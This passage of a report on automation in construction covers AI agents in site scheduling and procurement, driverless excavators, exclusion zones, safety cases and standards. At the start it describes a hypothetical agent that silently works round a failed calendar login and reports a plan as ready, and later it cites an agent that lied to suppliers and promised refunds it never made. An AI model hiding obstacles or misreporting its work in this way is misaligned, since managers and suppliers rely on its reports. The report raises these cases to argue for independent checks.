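An agent may also finish a task without mentioning an obstacle it met, and the omission can do more harm than the obstacle. Suppose the agent handling the steel delivery can't open the crane calendar because its password has expired. It finds last week's copy in an email, builds a plan from it and reports that the plan is ready. The site manager sees a complete plan with a crane slot and has no reason to phone the crane coordinator, who gave that slot to the roofers on Monday, so two crews turn up for the same crane. If the agent had reported the failed login, the manager could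 have settled the matter with one call.

Instructing the agent to report obstacles takes little effort and is worth doing, but a contractor shouldn't rely on it alone. The software that connects the agent to the calendar can log every attempt to read the calendar. Before anyone sees the plan, a simple program can compare the plan with that log and mark the crane slot "not checked" if the agent did not successfully read the calendar that day, so that the warning doesn't depend on the agent's own report.

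### Limiting what an agent can change

No single safeguard would cover the whole steel example.

| Safeguard | What it could stop | What could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | A duplicate order for twelve beams | A free change that leaves a crew idle |
| Separate rights to read and write | The agent moving a crane booking | A bad draft that a person approves |
| Feasibility check by scheduling software | Lifting the stairs before their beams are in place | A constraint missing from the schedule |
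| Confirmation from the supplier's own record | Booking a crane for a lorry that isn't coming | A mistake in the supplier's record |
| Named owner for each hand-off | "Probably Friday" becoming "Friday" | Whatever the owner has no time to check |

A spending limit needs to cover the daily total as well as each order, since an agent limited to $1,000 per order can still spend $20,000 by placing twenty orders. Even with both limits, money is a poor measure of harm on a site. The café's gloves were cheap, and moving a crane booking may cost nothing until the crew arrives and has no crane to use.

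Restricting what an agent can write works better because, as Samsami notes, this determines what an error can affect. The agent in the steel example can read the crane bookings but has no command to change them, so a mistaken plan stays a draft until the crane coordinator acts on it. Many sites may find this hard to enforce. In *Toward Agentic AI-Ready Workflows in Built Environment Organizations*, Ersoz, McHenry and colleagues (2026) judge that schedules and cost databases typically have few controls on what an agent can access. They add that whoever writes the agent's list of commands decides what it may do to the project's records, and that no current job description assigns that authority. The contractor should give it to someone who understands the work rather than to whoever installs the software.

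Scheduling software can check a plan after the agent proposes it or limit the agent's choices beforehand. *Guiding Large Language Models with Genetic Programming-Evolved Heuristic Knowledge* (2026) describes a scheduler that lists the activities that can start and has the language model pick one. The model may still choose badly, but only from that list. Either way, the software should use the site's own schedule. If the agent has rewritten the constraints and left out the link between the stairs and the beams, a check against its version will not detect the omission.

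The contractor should check an agent's account of its dealings with a supplier by matching the order number, quantity and date against the fabricator's system, or by having a named person at the fabricator confirm them. The agent's account alone is not enough. In an earlier vending simulation, an agent promised refunds that it never made and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. Matching by company name is risky because, as Srivastava notes, one subcontractor may appear under four identity numbers and three spellings across a contractor's systems.

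Commercial procurement systems may combine several such controls. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) ran 9,840 simulated negotiations between agents and deliberately left out the approval rules, cost databases, escalation procedures and human sign-offs used in real ones. Tests of an agent without controls therefore do not show how a system with good controls would perform, and good results from such a system do not justify removing them.

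The owner of a hand-off also needs enough time to review it. Samsami recommends stating review capacity as a number and comparing it with the volume of output. If the agents pass on 60 changes a day and each takes four minutes to check, the owner needs four hours. A site engineer with one hour to spare can check 15, and the contractor has to decide in advance whether the other 45 wait or go through unchecked.

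## Running earthmoving machines without operators

Once a site manager has decided to dig a trench next, an excavator operator still makes hundreds of smaller decisions about where to put the bucket in, how deep to cut, when the bucket is full and where to drop the soil. In a driverless excavator, software makes these decisions. It cannot make them all in advance because each scoop changes the shape of the ground.

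### From a target surface to a scoop

Researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university, have converted a 12-ton excavator to drive and dig by itself. In *Towards Autonomous Excavation Planning*, Terenzi and Hutter (2023) used it to dig a pit 15.6 m long, 11.5 m wide and about 1 m deep. They had no truck to take the soil away, so the machine had to pile it nearby and sometimes move the same soil twice.

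The software compared the existing ground with the planned pit to identify the soil above the target surface, which had to be removed. A lidar survey mapped the existing ground as a grid of heights with points 10 cm apart. A user drew the finished pit in Google Earth and marked where soil could be placed and which areas the machine had to avoid. The user also had to add a wire fence by hand because the lidar had missed it. The software planned the work in five stages.

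1. It chose where the excavator would stand. The machine worked backwards in lanes so that it never had to cross ground it had already dug. Because of the fence and the limited space, only two of the pit's four corners were possible starting points.
2. At each position, it chose a zone to dig and a zone for the soil, favouring short swings and places near the final heap.
3. It simulated about 30 starting points for the next scoop and picked the one that promised the most soil.
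4. It moved the bucket along a preset type of path. The bucket cut in to a depth of at most 30 cm, dragged soil towards the machine for up to 1.5 m and curled shut when full.
5. It compared the new ground with the target and repeated the last three stages until little soil remained. It then swept the edge of the bucket across the floor to level it.

The job took 4 hours 25 minutes and 380 scoops. An average cycle lasted 32 seconds: 14 for digging, 10 for swinging round and emptying the bucket, and 8 for returning. Terenzi and Hutter quote 30 seconds for human operators from another study, but warn that the machine, the soil and the method of unloading all affect the figure. Levelling reduced the average error in the pit floor from 9.7 cm to 7.2 cm. That is probably good enough for bulk digging, but a crew would have to trim the floor before pouring a slab on it. The same excavator had earlier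 shaped two embankments with average errors of 3 and 5 cm, according to *HEAP* (2021).

Terenzi and Hutter acknowledge that taking the biggest available scoop each time does not always minimise the number of scoops. In one simulation where they banned tipping behind the lanes, their planner also had the excavator surround itself with soil until it had nowhere to put the next bucketful.

### Moving the bucket through soil

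A planned path is only a list of positions and speeds. To follow it, the machine has to open valves that let oil into the cylinders of the arm, and oil responds late and unevenly. A small command may produce no movement at all, and the same valve opening moves an empty bucket faster than a full one. The usual remedy is a feedback controller, which measures the difference e between the wanted speed and the actual speed and sets the valve by

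command = Kp × e + Ki × (sum of e over time) + Kd × (rate of change of e).

The three constants determine how strongly the controller reacts to the present error, persistent errors and growing errors. Values that suit an arm close to the cab may be wrong for one at full stretch. Terenzi and Hutter used one set of values throughout and give this as one reason the pit floor was uneven.

The planner can't predict the exact force that soil will exert on the bucket. If the ground is harder than expected, the bucket falls behind its planned position and a position controller pushes harder, until the arm stalls or the machine starts to lift itself off the ground. The controller in *HEAP* regulated the digging force instead, which let the bucket take a shallower cut in harder soil.

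Force control also has limits. *Solving Robotics Tasks with Prior Demonstration via Exploration-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports tests of a learned controller on a real loader that a person drove forward into the pile. In densely packed wet sand and stone, the controller could not manage the forces from curling the bucket, and the boom and bucket vibrated.

A stall can also mean that the bucket has hit something solid. Zhai, Terenzi and colleagues (2025), in *ExT*, trained software to recognise this from the excavator's joint movements and forces, and to respond by opening the bucket and pulling back. The software did this on a real excavator after the bucket struck a buried rock. This protects the excavator but not a gas pipe, because the software detects the pipe only when the bucket hits it, so the ground survey described earlier is still necessary.

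### Programmed and learned control

Terenzi and Hutter's digging system uses programmed control, in which engineers write the rules and choose the constants. An engineer can read such a program to find out why the bucket went where it did. However, Zhai and colleagues point out that these programs need a lot of manual adjustment for each new task or excavator model.

The second approach is to learn from operators. A neural network learns from recordings of sensor readings and the operator's joystick movements to produce similar movements. Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *From Target Selection to Digging*, trained one on 104 scoops by professionals using a scaled-down excavator. With the network in control, the excavator lifted 6.52 kg per scoop, compared with 2.68 kg for a programmed dig. The programmed dig moved the arm through the same positions whatever the shape of the pile, so a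 planner like Terenzi and Hutter's would have been a stronger baseline.

The comparison with people is more informative. The last column of the table follows from the other two.

| Who dug | Soil per scoop | Time per scoop | Soil per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional operators | 6.95 kg | 32 s | 13.0 kg |
| Software | 6.32 kg | 42 s | 9.0 kg |
| The system's developer, by remote control | 5.15 kg | 45 s | 6.9 kg |

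The software nearly matched the professionals' load but took longer, partly because its times include starting up and finishing. It made only 15 scoops in this test, from one position and in one type of soil.

A network that copies operators may repeat one good scoop in the same place instead of spreading its scoops across the pile, according to *Vision Guided Target Conditioned Control for Autonomous Excavation* (2026). Zhao and colleagues therefore left the choice of place to a separate program that reads a lidar map. The simplest rule, "dig at the highest point", was unstable. Measurement noise moved the chosen point by more than 10 cm in 300 of about 1,050 pairs of successive maps of undisturbed soil. A program that changed target only when another place had scored clearly better for several maps in a row moved its target that far once. In six paired digs, however, the steadier program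 collected only about 5 percent more soil, and over half of that gain came from a single pair.

The third approach is reinforcement learning in simulation, the trial-and-error method that some schedulers also use. Simulated excavators can dig in many kinds of soil at once without breaking anything. Zhai and colleagues used a controller trained this way to collect 150,000 successful simulated digs, equivalent to about 15 days of continuous work. They then trained a single network on those digs, programmed arm movements and 2,000 collision recoveries that a person had steered in the simulator. On a real excavator, the network completed six cycles, averaging 36 seconds and 0.96 m³ of soil each. On average, it started digging 10.7 cm from the specified point and tipped the soil 6.5 cm from the target. It was about as fast as the programmed system, but six cycles are far weaker evidence of endurance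 than 380.

Simulation seems most useful where engineers would struggle to write the rules. *Towards Learning Boulder Excavation with Hydraulic Excavators* (Grütter, Terenzi and colleagues, 2025) describes software that learned to lift rocks 40 to 70 cm across with an ordinary bucket. It learned to drag the bucket along hard ground but cut straight into soft ground, although nobody had programmed either technique. It succeeded 70 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for human operators. A person still chose each rock by clicking on it in a camera image.

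Learned control can fail in conditions that the simulation did not cover. In *Heavy Metal Acrobatics*, Lorentz, Egli and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to swing a 5-tonne loader up and balance it on its two front wheels. During training, the angle of the loader's arm varied between 29 and 31 degrees, and the controller received no reading of that angle. On the real machine, the controller succeeded in all 12 attempts at 31 degrees and all 11 at 28 degrees, but at 34 degrees the loader tipped too far in 3 of 14. A machine's operating limits should therefore include the range covered in training, and only tests can show how far beyond that range the machine will work.

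Lorentz and colleagues also built a programmed controller that used a mathematical model of the loader. On flat ground, it balanced the loader as well as the learned controller did. The learned controller, though trained only on flat ground, could also drive over bumps 75 cm high, which the programmed one could not.

A contractor can combine several control methods in one machine. *IL-ACT* (Shahna, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combines a network trained on operators' movements that proposes joint speeds, a feedback controller that corrects them, and a final program that limits them according to the arm's stopping distance. The researchers have tested it only on a simulated 30-ton excavator, but this arrangement lets engineers test a fixed limit on speed, depth or reach separately from the network whose commands it restricts.

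### Machines now at work

Bedrock Robotics (2026), a San Francisco company, announced in August that its driverless excavators were working on three American projects, including a water treatment plant in Nevada. A site manager sets the initial plan, and a neural network then interprets the surroundings, plans the movement and controls the digging. A manager at Sundt, the contractor at the Nevada plant, told the trade magazine ENR that Bedrock's excavators made up about 10 percent of equipment use on one large earthmoving job. A colleague described the task as "super routine".

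In Switzerland, the contractor KIBAG is using a 22-ton excavator made by Korea's Develon and automated by Gravis Robotics, a company founded by ETH Zurich researchers. Hub-4's *Develon reaches new milestone in Autonomous Earthmoving* reports that the site manager at a former quarry in Tuggen set it to dig a trench 300 m long, 6 m wide and 3 m deep. KIBAG will fill the trench with rocky material to stop the hillside from slipping. People judged the existing soil too weak and chose what should replace it, and a technical supervisor watches the machine. KIBAG owns the land, which matters because Swiss rules on such machines in public spaces are still unclear.

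The size of the job is uncertain. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *HD현대사이트솔루션, 무인 자율 굴착기 첫 인도* describes the planned excavation as 1 km long, 12 m wide and 3 m deep, almost seven times the volume of the shorter trench, which may be the first part of it.

Gravis also sells the technology as an aid for operators. An operator can load the site's design file and see the target surface, the boundaries and the buried pipes on a tablet in the cab, according to Power Progress' *Gravis Robotics brings Physical AI to construction* (2026). A contractor can therefore use similar equipment to advise operators first and decide later whether to run the machines without them.

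Crewline, an American startup, began with a simpler machine, a driverless roller that compacted soil for 30 days on an airport extension in Austin, Texas. Fast Company reports that the foreman draws a boundary on a tablet and presses a button, and the roller then works within the boundary in straight lines at about 3 mph (5 km/h). The foreman still has to decide whether the ground is ready. The contractor reported no accidents, but by the rule of thumb used earlier, 30 days without an accident rule out only accident rates above about one every ten days.

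Komatsu's trucks are at an earlier stage. Komatsu (2025) announced that it would work with TIER IV, a Japanese developer of self-driving software, to automate two types of dump truck by fiscal 2027. In November 2026, The Construction Index's *Komatsu to develop driverless dump truck systems* reported that the two companies were developing systems for three models and aimed to deploy them at quarries and construction sites in 2027. Self-driving software can steer a truck and avoid obstacles, but a dispatcher or another program still has to choose where the truck loads and tips.

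Komatsu is further along with its driverless bulldozers and excavators, which use software from the American company AIM. They are already working for customers in the United States and should reach Japan from 2027, according to iVT International. Its competitor Caterpillar announced five types of autonomous construction machine in January 2026. Waldschmidt (2026), in *Caterpillar Previews 5 Autonomous Equipment Lines at CES*, reports that Caterpillar's driverless 100-ton trucks had hauled more than 2 million tons at a Virginia quarry in just over a year. That is at least 20,000 loads, far more experience than at any of the building sites, but a quarry's haul roads change less than a building site's.

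### Keeping people out or sharing the ground

The main design choice for these machines is whether people may work near them. In an exclusion area, the machine does not have to recognise people, because nobody should be there. The contractor instead has to set the boundary correctly on the ground and in the software, control every entrance, and confirm that nobody is inside before the machines start.

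Exclusion areas tend to fail when somebody has a reason to go in. A surveyor needs one more measurement, a mechanic wants to free a stuck machine, or a driver takes a short cut because the way round is long. Others assume the area is clear, as the supervisors did in the single-lane mine collision described earlier. The contractor should therefore make it quick to pause the machines and let people in.

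Keeping people away from the machines also takes up space and time. If pipe layers normally follow 20 m behind an excavator but an exclusion area keeps them 50 m back, an extra 30 m of trench stays open and unsupported, which may itself be dangerous. On a narrow street, the exclusion area could cover the whole site. Exclusion areas suit dams, quarries and large earthworks, where machines can work for hours without anyone on foot nearby.

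Bedrock says its excavators need no barriers because they stop if a person or unauthorised object comes too close. This leaves the rest of the site open, but the machine has to detect every person early enough to stop. An excavator can be dangerous even when its tracks are still. If its upper body turns at 10 revolutions a minute with the bucket 9 m from the centre, the bucket moves at 9.4 m/s. If the system then takes half a second to react and another second to brake, the bucket travels 9.4 m, a sixth of a circle, before it stops. The system therefore has to detect people far to the side of the bucket, including those whom the arm or a heap of soil may hide. Crewline's roller, with a one-second delay and braking at 2 m/s², would stop in about 2 m.

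Mud on a lens, dust, or a worker crouching in a trench can cause detection to fail. Even a very low failure rate may matter on a busy site. If people come close to a machine 50 times a day and the system misses one approach in 10,000, it will miss one about every 200 working days. With ten machines, that becomes one every 20 working days. Most misses would injure nobody, but the contractor might not learn of them. False alarms also cause problems, since 60 unnecessary stops of 30 seconds waste half an hour a day and may tempt staff to make the system less sensitive.

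Restarting also depends on detection. Fox News reports that a Bedrock machine that has stopped for a person can resume without manual intervention once the person is at a safe distance. This is a pause rather than a safe stop, so the system has to distinguish a person who has left from one who has stepped down into the trench.

Shared areas suit slow machines, open ground and work that crews must do close by. Some systems add a boundary, but not always to keep people out. The one that Crewline's foreman draws only keeps the roller in, so the roller still relies on cameras and emergency stops. A contractor with enough room should probably start with an exclusion area, because it is easier to check a gate than to prove that sensors will detect everyone. People can work closer to the machines later, starting with the slowest ones.

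### Choosing the movement and choosing the work

Bedrock's excavator chooses its own movements while carrying out work chosen by the site manager. The machine may decide where the next scoop begins, but a person has already decided that this trench comes before the drain, that the soil is dry enough and that the trucks should go to the eastern heap. Terenzi and Hutter's system also chose the order in which to dig the pit and where to put the soil in the meantime, though the decision to dig a pit was still the user's.

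Operators often make both kinds of choice. Crewline's chief executive, Frederik Filz-Reiterdank, told Fast Company that bulldozer and excavator operators act as managers on the ground, reading the plans and directing the flow of soil. He said this work is much harder to replace than driving a roller. A contractor that automates an excavator may lose this coordination without noticing, unless someone else takes it on.

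In coordinated fleets, software would also make the second kind of choice. Crewline plans to have its system send the roller automatically once a bulldozer has brought a patch of ground to the right height. Bedrock wants fleets whose machines divide up whole jobs and carry them out. Kajima's A4CSEL already releases tasks to a fleet automatically, although people prepare the overall plan.

Coordinating machines could bring a larger benefit than improving the excavator. *Coordinated Control of Multiple Construction Machines Using LLM-Generated Behavior Trees* (2026) notes that improving one machine need not improve the whole job. If an excavator fills a truck with four 32-second scoops and a truck arrives every three minutes, the excavator waits 52 seconds per truck. Faster digging would only lengthen the wait, but adding another truck would move more soil.

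The software also needs better information to assign jobs than to control a machine's movements. A patch of ground can be at the right height and still be too wet to compact. A bulldozer operator would notice the mud and tell the roller driver to wait, but software that checks only the height would send the roller. Before letting software assign a fleet's work, a contractor should list the conditions that operators check when passing a job on, and make sure the system measures each one or prompts somebody to check it.

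### Why crane lifting is harder

Most driverless earthmoving machines can respond to doubt by stopping. On a tower crane, a sudden stop makes the load swing. If the trolley that carries the hook is moving at speed v and halts abruptly, a load on a rope of length L swings to each side by about

v × √(L ÷ g),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². At 1 m/s with 40 m of rope, that is about 2 m each way, and each full swing takes nearly 13 seconds. The crane can cancel most of the swing by halving its speed, waiting half a swing and then stopping, but it travels about 3 m further while it waits. The controller has to choose between a load that swings and a crane that keeps moving, and wind can upset either plan.

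Zhao and colleagues describe earlier work in which a learned controller reduced the swing of a hanging gripper on a material-handling machine. But a lift also requires workers to attach the load and guide it into place, so an exclusion area cannot keep everyone away. Somebody must also judge whether the slings are secure, whether the load's weight matches the paperwork and whether the structure below is ready to carry it.

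## Showing that the system is reliable enough

An autonomous excavator that digs well for a week can do the job, but a week is little evidence of how often it will fail. The contractor needs to know the failure rate before the operator leaves the cab, because afterwards nobody will be there to notice mud or a person in the trench.

Automated systems are usually judged against people doing the same work. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice that the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum drew up with mine operators and machine makers, recommends that a driverless operation should be at least as safe as a manned one, even if the machines lose contact with the control system. The code covers mines and quarries, but building sites have the same machines and many of the same hazards. It is still on the regulator's website, on a page updated in February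 2025 (WorkSafe Western Australia's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*).

### Removing the operator in stages

The department advises mines to start small and simple and build up gradually. A contractor could do this in seven stages.

| Stage | Evidence needed to move on | What should reverse the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set operating limits | A way to measure each limit and stop the machine when conditions pass it | A change to the site, such as a steeper ramp |
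| 2. List the hazards | A control and a test for every hazard | An incident that nobody had listed |
| 3. Test in simulation | Passes in every listed hazard, including cases new to the developers | Real readings that differ from the simulated ones |
| 4. Let the system decide without acting | No dangerous decision in a number of cases fixed beforehand | A dangerous decision, or a good one based on wrong data |
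| 5. Let it act with an operator present | The planned hours completed and every takeover explained | A takeover that prevented harm |
| 6. Remove the operator | Stop tests passed and the operator's other duties reassigned | A failure to stop, or movement without a command |
| 7. Retest after changes | Passes in every test that the change could affect | An untested change on a working machine |

An operating limit is useful only if somebody can tell when the site has passed it. A contractor might enforce "No work on wet ramps" with a rain gauge, but the gauge would miss water from other sources. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a report for the American workplace safety institute NIOSH, describes driverless trucks that skidded on roads the mine's own water carts had just wetted. A better rule would close the ramp after rain or watering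 until somebody has driven it.

The Western Australian code's starting list of hazards includes lost communications, a junction that exists only in the software, a person restarting a truck remotely without knowing what is around it, and the departure of staff who understand the system. In many methods of finding hazards, analysts suppose that a part fails and work out what would follow. Haight and Burgess-Limerick warn that these methods can miss accidents in which every part works as designed, as when a driver restarted a stopped truck and moved off before it had begun broadcasting its position to the others. They recommend also going through each task with the people who do it and studying how people and software affect each other.

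In simulation, a contractor can test situations that would be too dangerous to create on site, such as a brake failure while somebody crosses below. The contractor should withhold some scenarios from the developers, who might otherwise tune the software to the test. Replaying a real day's work also shows whether the simulated truck slips in the same places as the real one. No standard test exists, however. *Haul truck safety research* (Bickson, 2022), a NIOSH presentation on collision warning systems, lists standard test and simulation methods among the gaps, along with methods for testing false alarms.

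In the fourth stage, often called shadow mode, the system receives live data and records what it would do while people work as usual. If it would have sent a truck to the near bay and the foreman chose the far one, somebody who knows the site reviews the record and judges which choice was better. An ordering agent can go through the same stage by drafting orders while staff place their own. The limitation is that only the staff's decisions are carried out. In the truck example, nobody finds out whether the ramp to the near bay would have held, or what the system would have done next if it had not.

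Once the system acts with an operator in the cab, each takeover may indicate a fault. Suppose operators take over 12 times in 3,000 hours, and simulator replays show that two of those cases would have ended in a collision without the takeover. The system has then had two dangerous faults, even though no accident was recorded. Haight and Burgess-Limerick list undue reliance on a "safety driver" among the known risks of such testing. An operator who has had nothing to do for weeks may react late or cause an error. One operator accidentally switched a truck to manual 15 seconds before it ran onto a roadside bank.

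The first machine without an operator should work alone, in daylight, on dry ground and inside an exclusion area. The code's list of reportable incidents is a useful guide to when operators should be put back. Mines have to report a machine that fails to stop on command, moves without a command or leaves its area because of a malfunction, but not one that only fails to start. After an incident like these, the contractor should put operators back on every machine with the same software, since the others probably share the fault.

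The department recommends recording which version of the system each test applied to, and testing again after repairs and upgrades. Moving a camera calls for new detection tests, and a new haul route calls for a drive along it. Changes to settings also need testing. One drill rig crossed into a manned area because its updated boundary was wrong.

### Making the safety case

The results of these stages go into a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a claim narrow enough to test, such as "In dry daylight, at up to 30 km/h, driverless trucks on the north haul road are at least as safe for people as manned trucks." That claim depends on others, including that people rarely enter the road, that a truck will stop in time if somebody does, and that somebody will close the road when it is wet.

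A truck travelling at 30 km/h, with a one-second delay and braking at 2 m/s², needs about 26 m to stop. Suppose it detects a dummy at 50 m or more in all 300 staged tests. These results support the claim that it stops in time, but only if the dummy resembles a real person and the person is not hidden until the truck is within 26 m. A water cart parked beside the road could break the second assumption. Because the safety case includes these assumptions, a foreman who knows where the carts park can challenge it, which would be much harder with a folder of test certificates.

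Western Australian mines produce a similar document for the regulator, a project management plan, which covers the system's limitations, backup systems, commissioning, training and methods of investigating failures. A safety case must also include an argument that the test results are good enough.

The supplier and the contractor each hold part of the evidence. NSW Resources Regulator's *Principal hazard* (2025) lists five controls for preventing collisions involving autonomous equipment, all of which inspectors in New South Wales will check. A supplier can do much of the testing for two of them, collision avoidance and the autonomous system itself, before delivery. The other three depend heavily on how the site is run: the layout of vehicle areas, the separation of people from vehicles, and the isolation of a machine's energy sources.

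### What the standards require

The main international standard for these machines is ISO 17757. Its second edition, *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), is still current after a review in 2024. It covers driverless and partly driverless machines for earthmoving and mining, but not remote control. Many of its provisions also suit other autonomous machines on worksites.

ISO's *Engins de terrassement et exploitation minière* (2019) requires a documented risk assessment and the reduction of every identified risk to an acceptable level. Each machine must be able to stop itself, and people must be able to halt it from a safe distance. If a supervisor monitors machines remotely, a single system must be able to halt all of them, and they may not move again until a person acts. Each machine must also show which mode it is in. ISO recommends a flashing blue light for autonomous operation and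 flashing green for manual.

The braking tests for wheeled machines cover both modes, but ISO starts measuring when the brakes receive the machine's own command to stop. That leaves out the time the machine takes to detect a person and decide to brake, so a truck can pass the test and still stop too late. A contractor should ask the supplier for the whole delay and test it on site.

Buyers should also check which edition a supplier has followed. The 2019 edition added brake and steering tests adapted to autonomous operation, more guidance on cybersecurity, and a form for showing compliance with each requirement, which a contractor can ask the supplier to complete. It also redefined the "all-stop" system. ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017) defines this as a system that halts every driverless machine in the autonomous area, while under the 2019 definition it halts the machines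 that the operator is monitoring. If two supervisors share an area, the contractor should test which machines each of them can stop.

ISO 17757 refers to functional-safety standards such as ISO 13849 and IEC 61508 for the reliability of the controls. These apply to individual safety functions, such as "stop when the supervisor presses the button", and limit how often the parts behind each function may fail dangerously. Under ISO 13849, the limit depends on how badly somebody could be hurt, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. Performance level d, the second strictest of five, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers calculate the rate of dangerous failures from the failure rates of the components, the number of independent channels and the share of faults that the system detects by itself.

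A camera that works perfectly can still fail to recognise a worker crouching in a trench. The calculation covers only component failures, so it does not include this error. ISO 17757 therefore treats detection separately and lists four kinds of error: missing an object or detecting it late, reporting an object that is not there, locating an object wrongly, and misclassifying it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick consider the existing standards and guidelines incomplete because they do not sufficiently address how people and automated machines work together.

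### How many hours are enough

The rule of thumb used earlier for checked decisions also works for hours of operation. If dangerous events occur at a steady rate r per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−r × n), which falls to 5 percent when r × n is about 3. After n hours without an event, a contractor can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below

3 ÷ n.

To show that a fault happens less than once per 1,000 hours, the contractor needs 3,000 hours of operation without a fault. Fourteen machines, each working 4,000 hours a year, could complete these in about three weeks. If one fault occurs, the required total rises to about 4,740 hours. The contractor has to set the number of hours in advance and count every fault. A team that restarts the count after each fault without fixing anything will eventually get 3,000 fault-free hours by luck. With a true rate of one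 fault per 1,000 hours, that takes about 19,000 hours on average.

Deaths are too rare for this method. In recent years, roughly 10 in every 100,000 American construction workers have died at work annually. If each works 2,000 hours a year, that is about one death per 20 million worker-hours, so showing a lower rate takes 60 million hours without a death. The 14 machines, which together run for 56,000 hours a year, would need more than 1,000 years. Even the world's 1,070 driverless haul trucks (a 2022 count cited by Haight and Burgess-Limerick) would need more than nine years if each worked 6,000 hours a year.

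Software updates shorten the useful record further. If the 14 machines receive new software every month, each version runs for about 4,700 hours in total. That is enough to show only that faults occur less than once per 1,600 hours, unless the contractor has good evidence that the update did not affect the function being assessed.

These sums also treat machine-hours and worker-hours as equal, although they measure different things. Suppose moving a million cubic metres of soil takes 100,000 worker-hours with drivers and 25,000 without, and one person gets hurt either way. The injury rate per worker-hour is four times higher with driverless machines, even though the number of injuries is the same. Injuries to anyone per million cubic metres would be a fairer measure. The general construction rate is also a poor baseline because it includes falls from roofs, so a contractor should compare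 driverless earthmoving with manned earthmoving.

出石 and 浜本 report no accidents at Naruse Dam from the start of full-scale automation in 2020 to mid-2024, but they do not define an accident or give the machine-hours. If all 14 machines had worked 4,000 hours in each of four seasons, they would have run for 224,000 hours. This is probably an overestimate, because snow closes the dam for about five months a year. That many hours without an accident would rule out accident rates above about one per 75,000 machine-hours. The record is good evidence that accidents were not frequent, but it covers less than half a percent of the hours needed to draw conclusions about deaths. It also reflects the site's own rules, which Kajima wrote because no law or manual covered the work.

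Bedrock Robotics removed the operators from its excavators after a year of supervised testing on active sites. Its announcement does not give the number of test hours, takeovers or faults. If ten excavators had each worked 2,000 hours without a dangerous fault, those 20,000 hours would have been enough to show a dangerous fault rate below one per 6,700 hours. The announcement mentions "tens of thousands of hours in the field", but those hours were for training the software, so they do not count as a test of the finished version.

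### Driverless and manned trucks compared

Mines have used driverless trucks long enough for researchers to compare them with manned ones. Pascoe's doctoral thesis, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), the first study of its kind, examined what had led to a loss of control and compared the causes of incidents with the experiences of people who worked around the trucks. A later paper from the same university, *From truck driver to systems engineer* (2023), used interviews with 25 mine employees to study how their work had changed.

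*From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) analysed 998 safety incidents at one Western Australian mine from the 2014 to 2018 financial years. Manned trucks averaged 968 incidents per million hours driven, and driverless trucks averaged 866, about 11 percent fewer. This difference could be due to chance, because even if the incidents were split evenly between the fleets, which would give the most precise comparison, the 95 percent confidence interval for driverless trucks would run from 21 percent fewer incidents to 1 percent more.

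The causes differed more clearly. The most common hazard for manned trucks was the driver's awareness, while for driverless trucks it was the condition of the haul road, including objects that the truck may or may not identify. Pascoe and colleagues conclude that automation changed the mine's risks instead of eliminating them. A contractor who replaces drivers with software may therefore have to spend more on keeping the road clear.

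Results were much better at another Western Australian mine, BHP's Jimblebar. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024), a University of Queensland white paper, reports that the mine's rate of haul-truck incidents fell by more than 90 percent over four years, during which it introduced driverless trucks. The figure covers manned and driverless trucks together, and the mine may also have improved its roads and traffic rules during that time. The collision between the driverless truck and the water cart happened at Jimblebar too, so a large fall in incidents does not rule out serious ones.

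Differences in recording can distort these comparisons. A driverless truck can log every hard stop, while drivers have to report their own near misses. One mine learned only from a truck's replay that a light vehicle had passed within 10 m of the truck, because the driver had not reported it. If the mine that Pascoe and colleagues studied recorded incidents with driverless trucks more fully than those with driven trucks, the real advantage of driverless trucks was larger than 11 percent.

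Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 61 incidents with automated equipment in the Western Australian regulator's public summaries from 2010 to May 2021, 53 of them involving haul trucks. In 18 cases, a manned vehicle crossed a driverless truck's path, and seven of these ended in a collision. Ten other incidents involved a loss of traction on wet roads. Calculating an accident rate would also require the hours worked, but the summaries are a good source of test cases, because testing a truck alone on a dry road would not have revealed either problem.

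Komatsu's *AHS and Safety*, a promotional article, claims that there have been no injuries related to autonomous haul trucks since 2008. The claim is wrong if it covers all makes of truck, because the Jimblebar collision injured the water cart's driver. A record with no injuries for Komatsu's trucks alone could be strong evidence, but a buyer would need to know how many hours the trucks had operated and what counted as an injury.

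### Evidence that comes sooner

Contractors can learn faster from events that happen more often than accidents. If people come within a moving machine's stopping distance 20 times in one month and five times in the next, after the contractor has moved a gate, the move has probably helped. The contractor can see this long before there are enough accidents to compare. It is less certain how many injuries the change prevents, because the proportion of these approaches that end in injury may differ between manned and driverless machines. Software brakes consistently but cannot exchange a nod with somebody about to cross.

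A contractor can test how the system handles rare events by staging them. By the same 3/n rule, detecting a dummy 300 times in a row shows a miss rate below 1 percent, but showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 detections in a row. The contractor can concentrate on difficult cases, such as dusk, dust or a person lying down, so 300 hard tests may be worth more than thousands of easy ones.

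Engineers can also combine the results for separate components, provided the components fail independently. Two detectors that each miss one person in 100 would then together miss one in 10,000. But if dust blinds both detectors for one person in 1,000, together they will miss about 11 in 10,000. The contractor therefore has to test them together in dust as well as separately.

Some of this evidence carries over to a new site. Brake tests on the same truck with the same load, slope and surface should still apply, but the number of people who step into its path may be very different. At a quarry where somebody comes near a machine every 10 hours, 20,000 hours of work include 2,000 encounters. A housing site with one encounter an hour reaches that number in 2,000 hours, so each hour at the quarry provides only a tenth as much evidence about this hazard. Quarry staff also get to know the machines,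 while new subcontractors keep arriving on a building site. A contractor who brings a proven machine to a new site can reuse much of its safety case, but should recheck every assumption, repeat the detection and stopping tests, and start with an operator in the cab.

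## Supervising many machines at once

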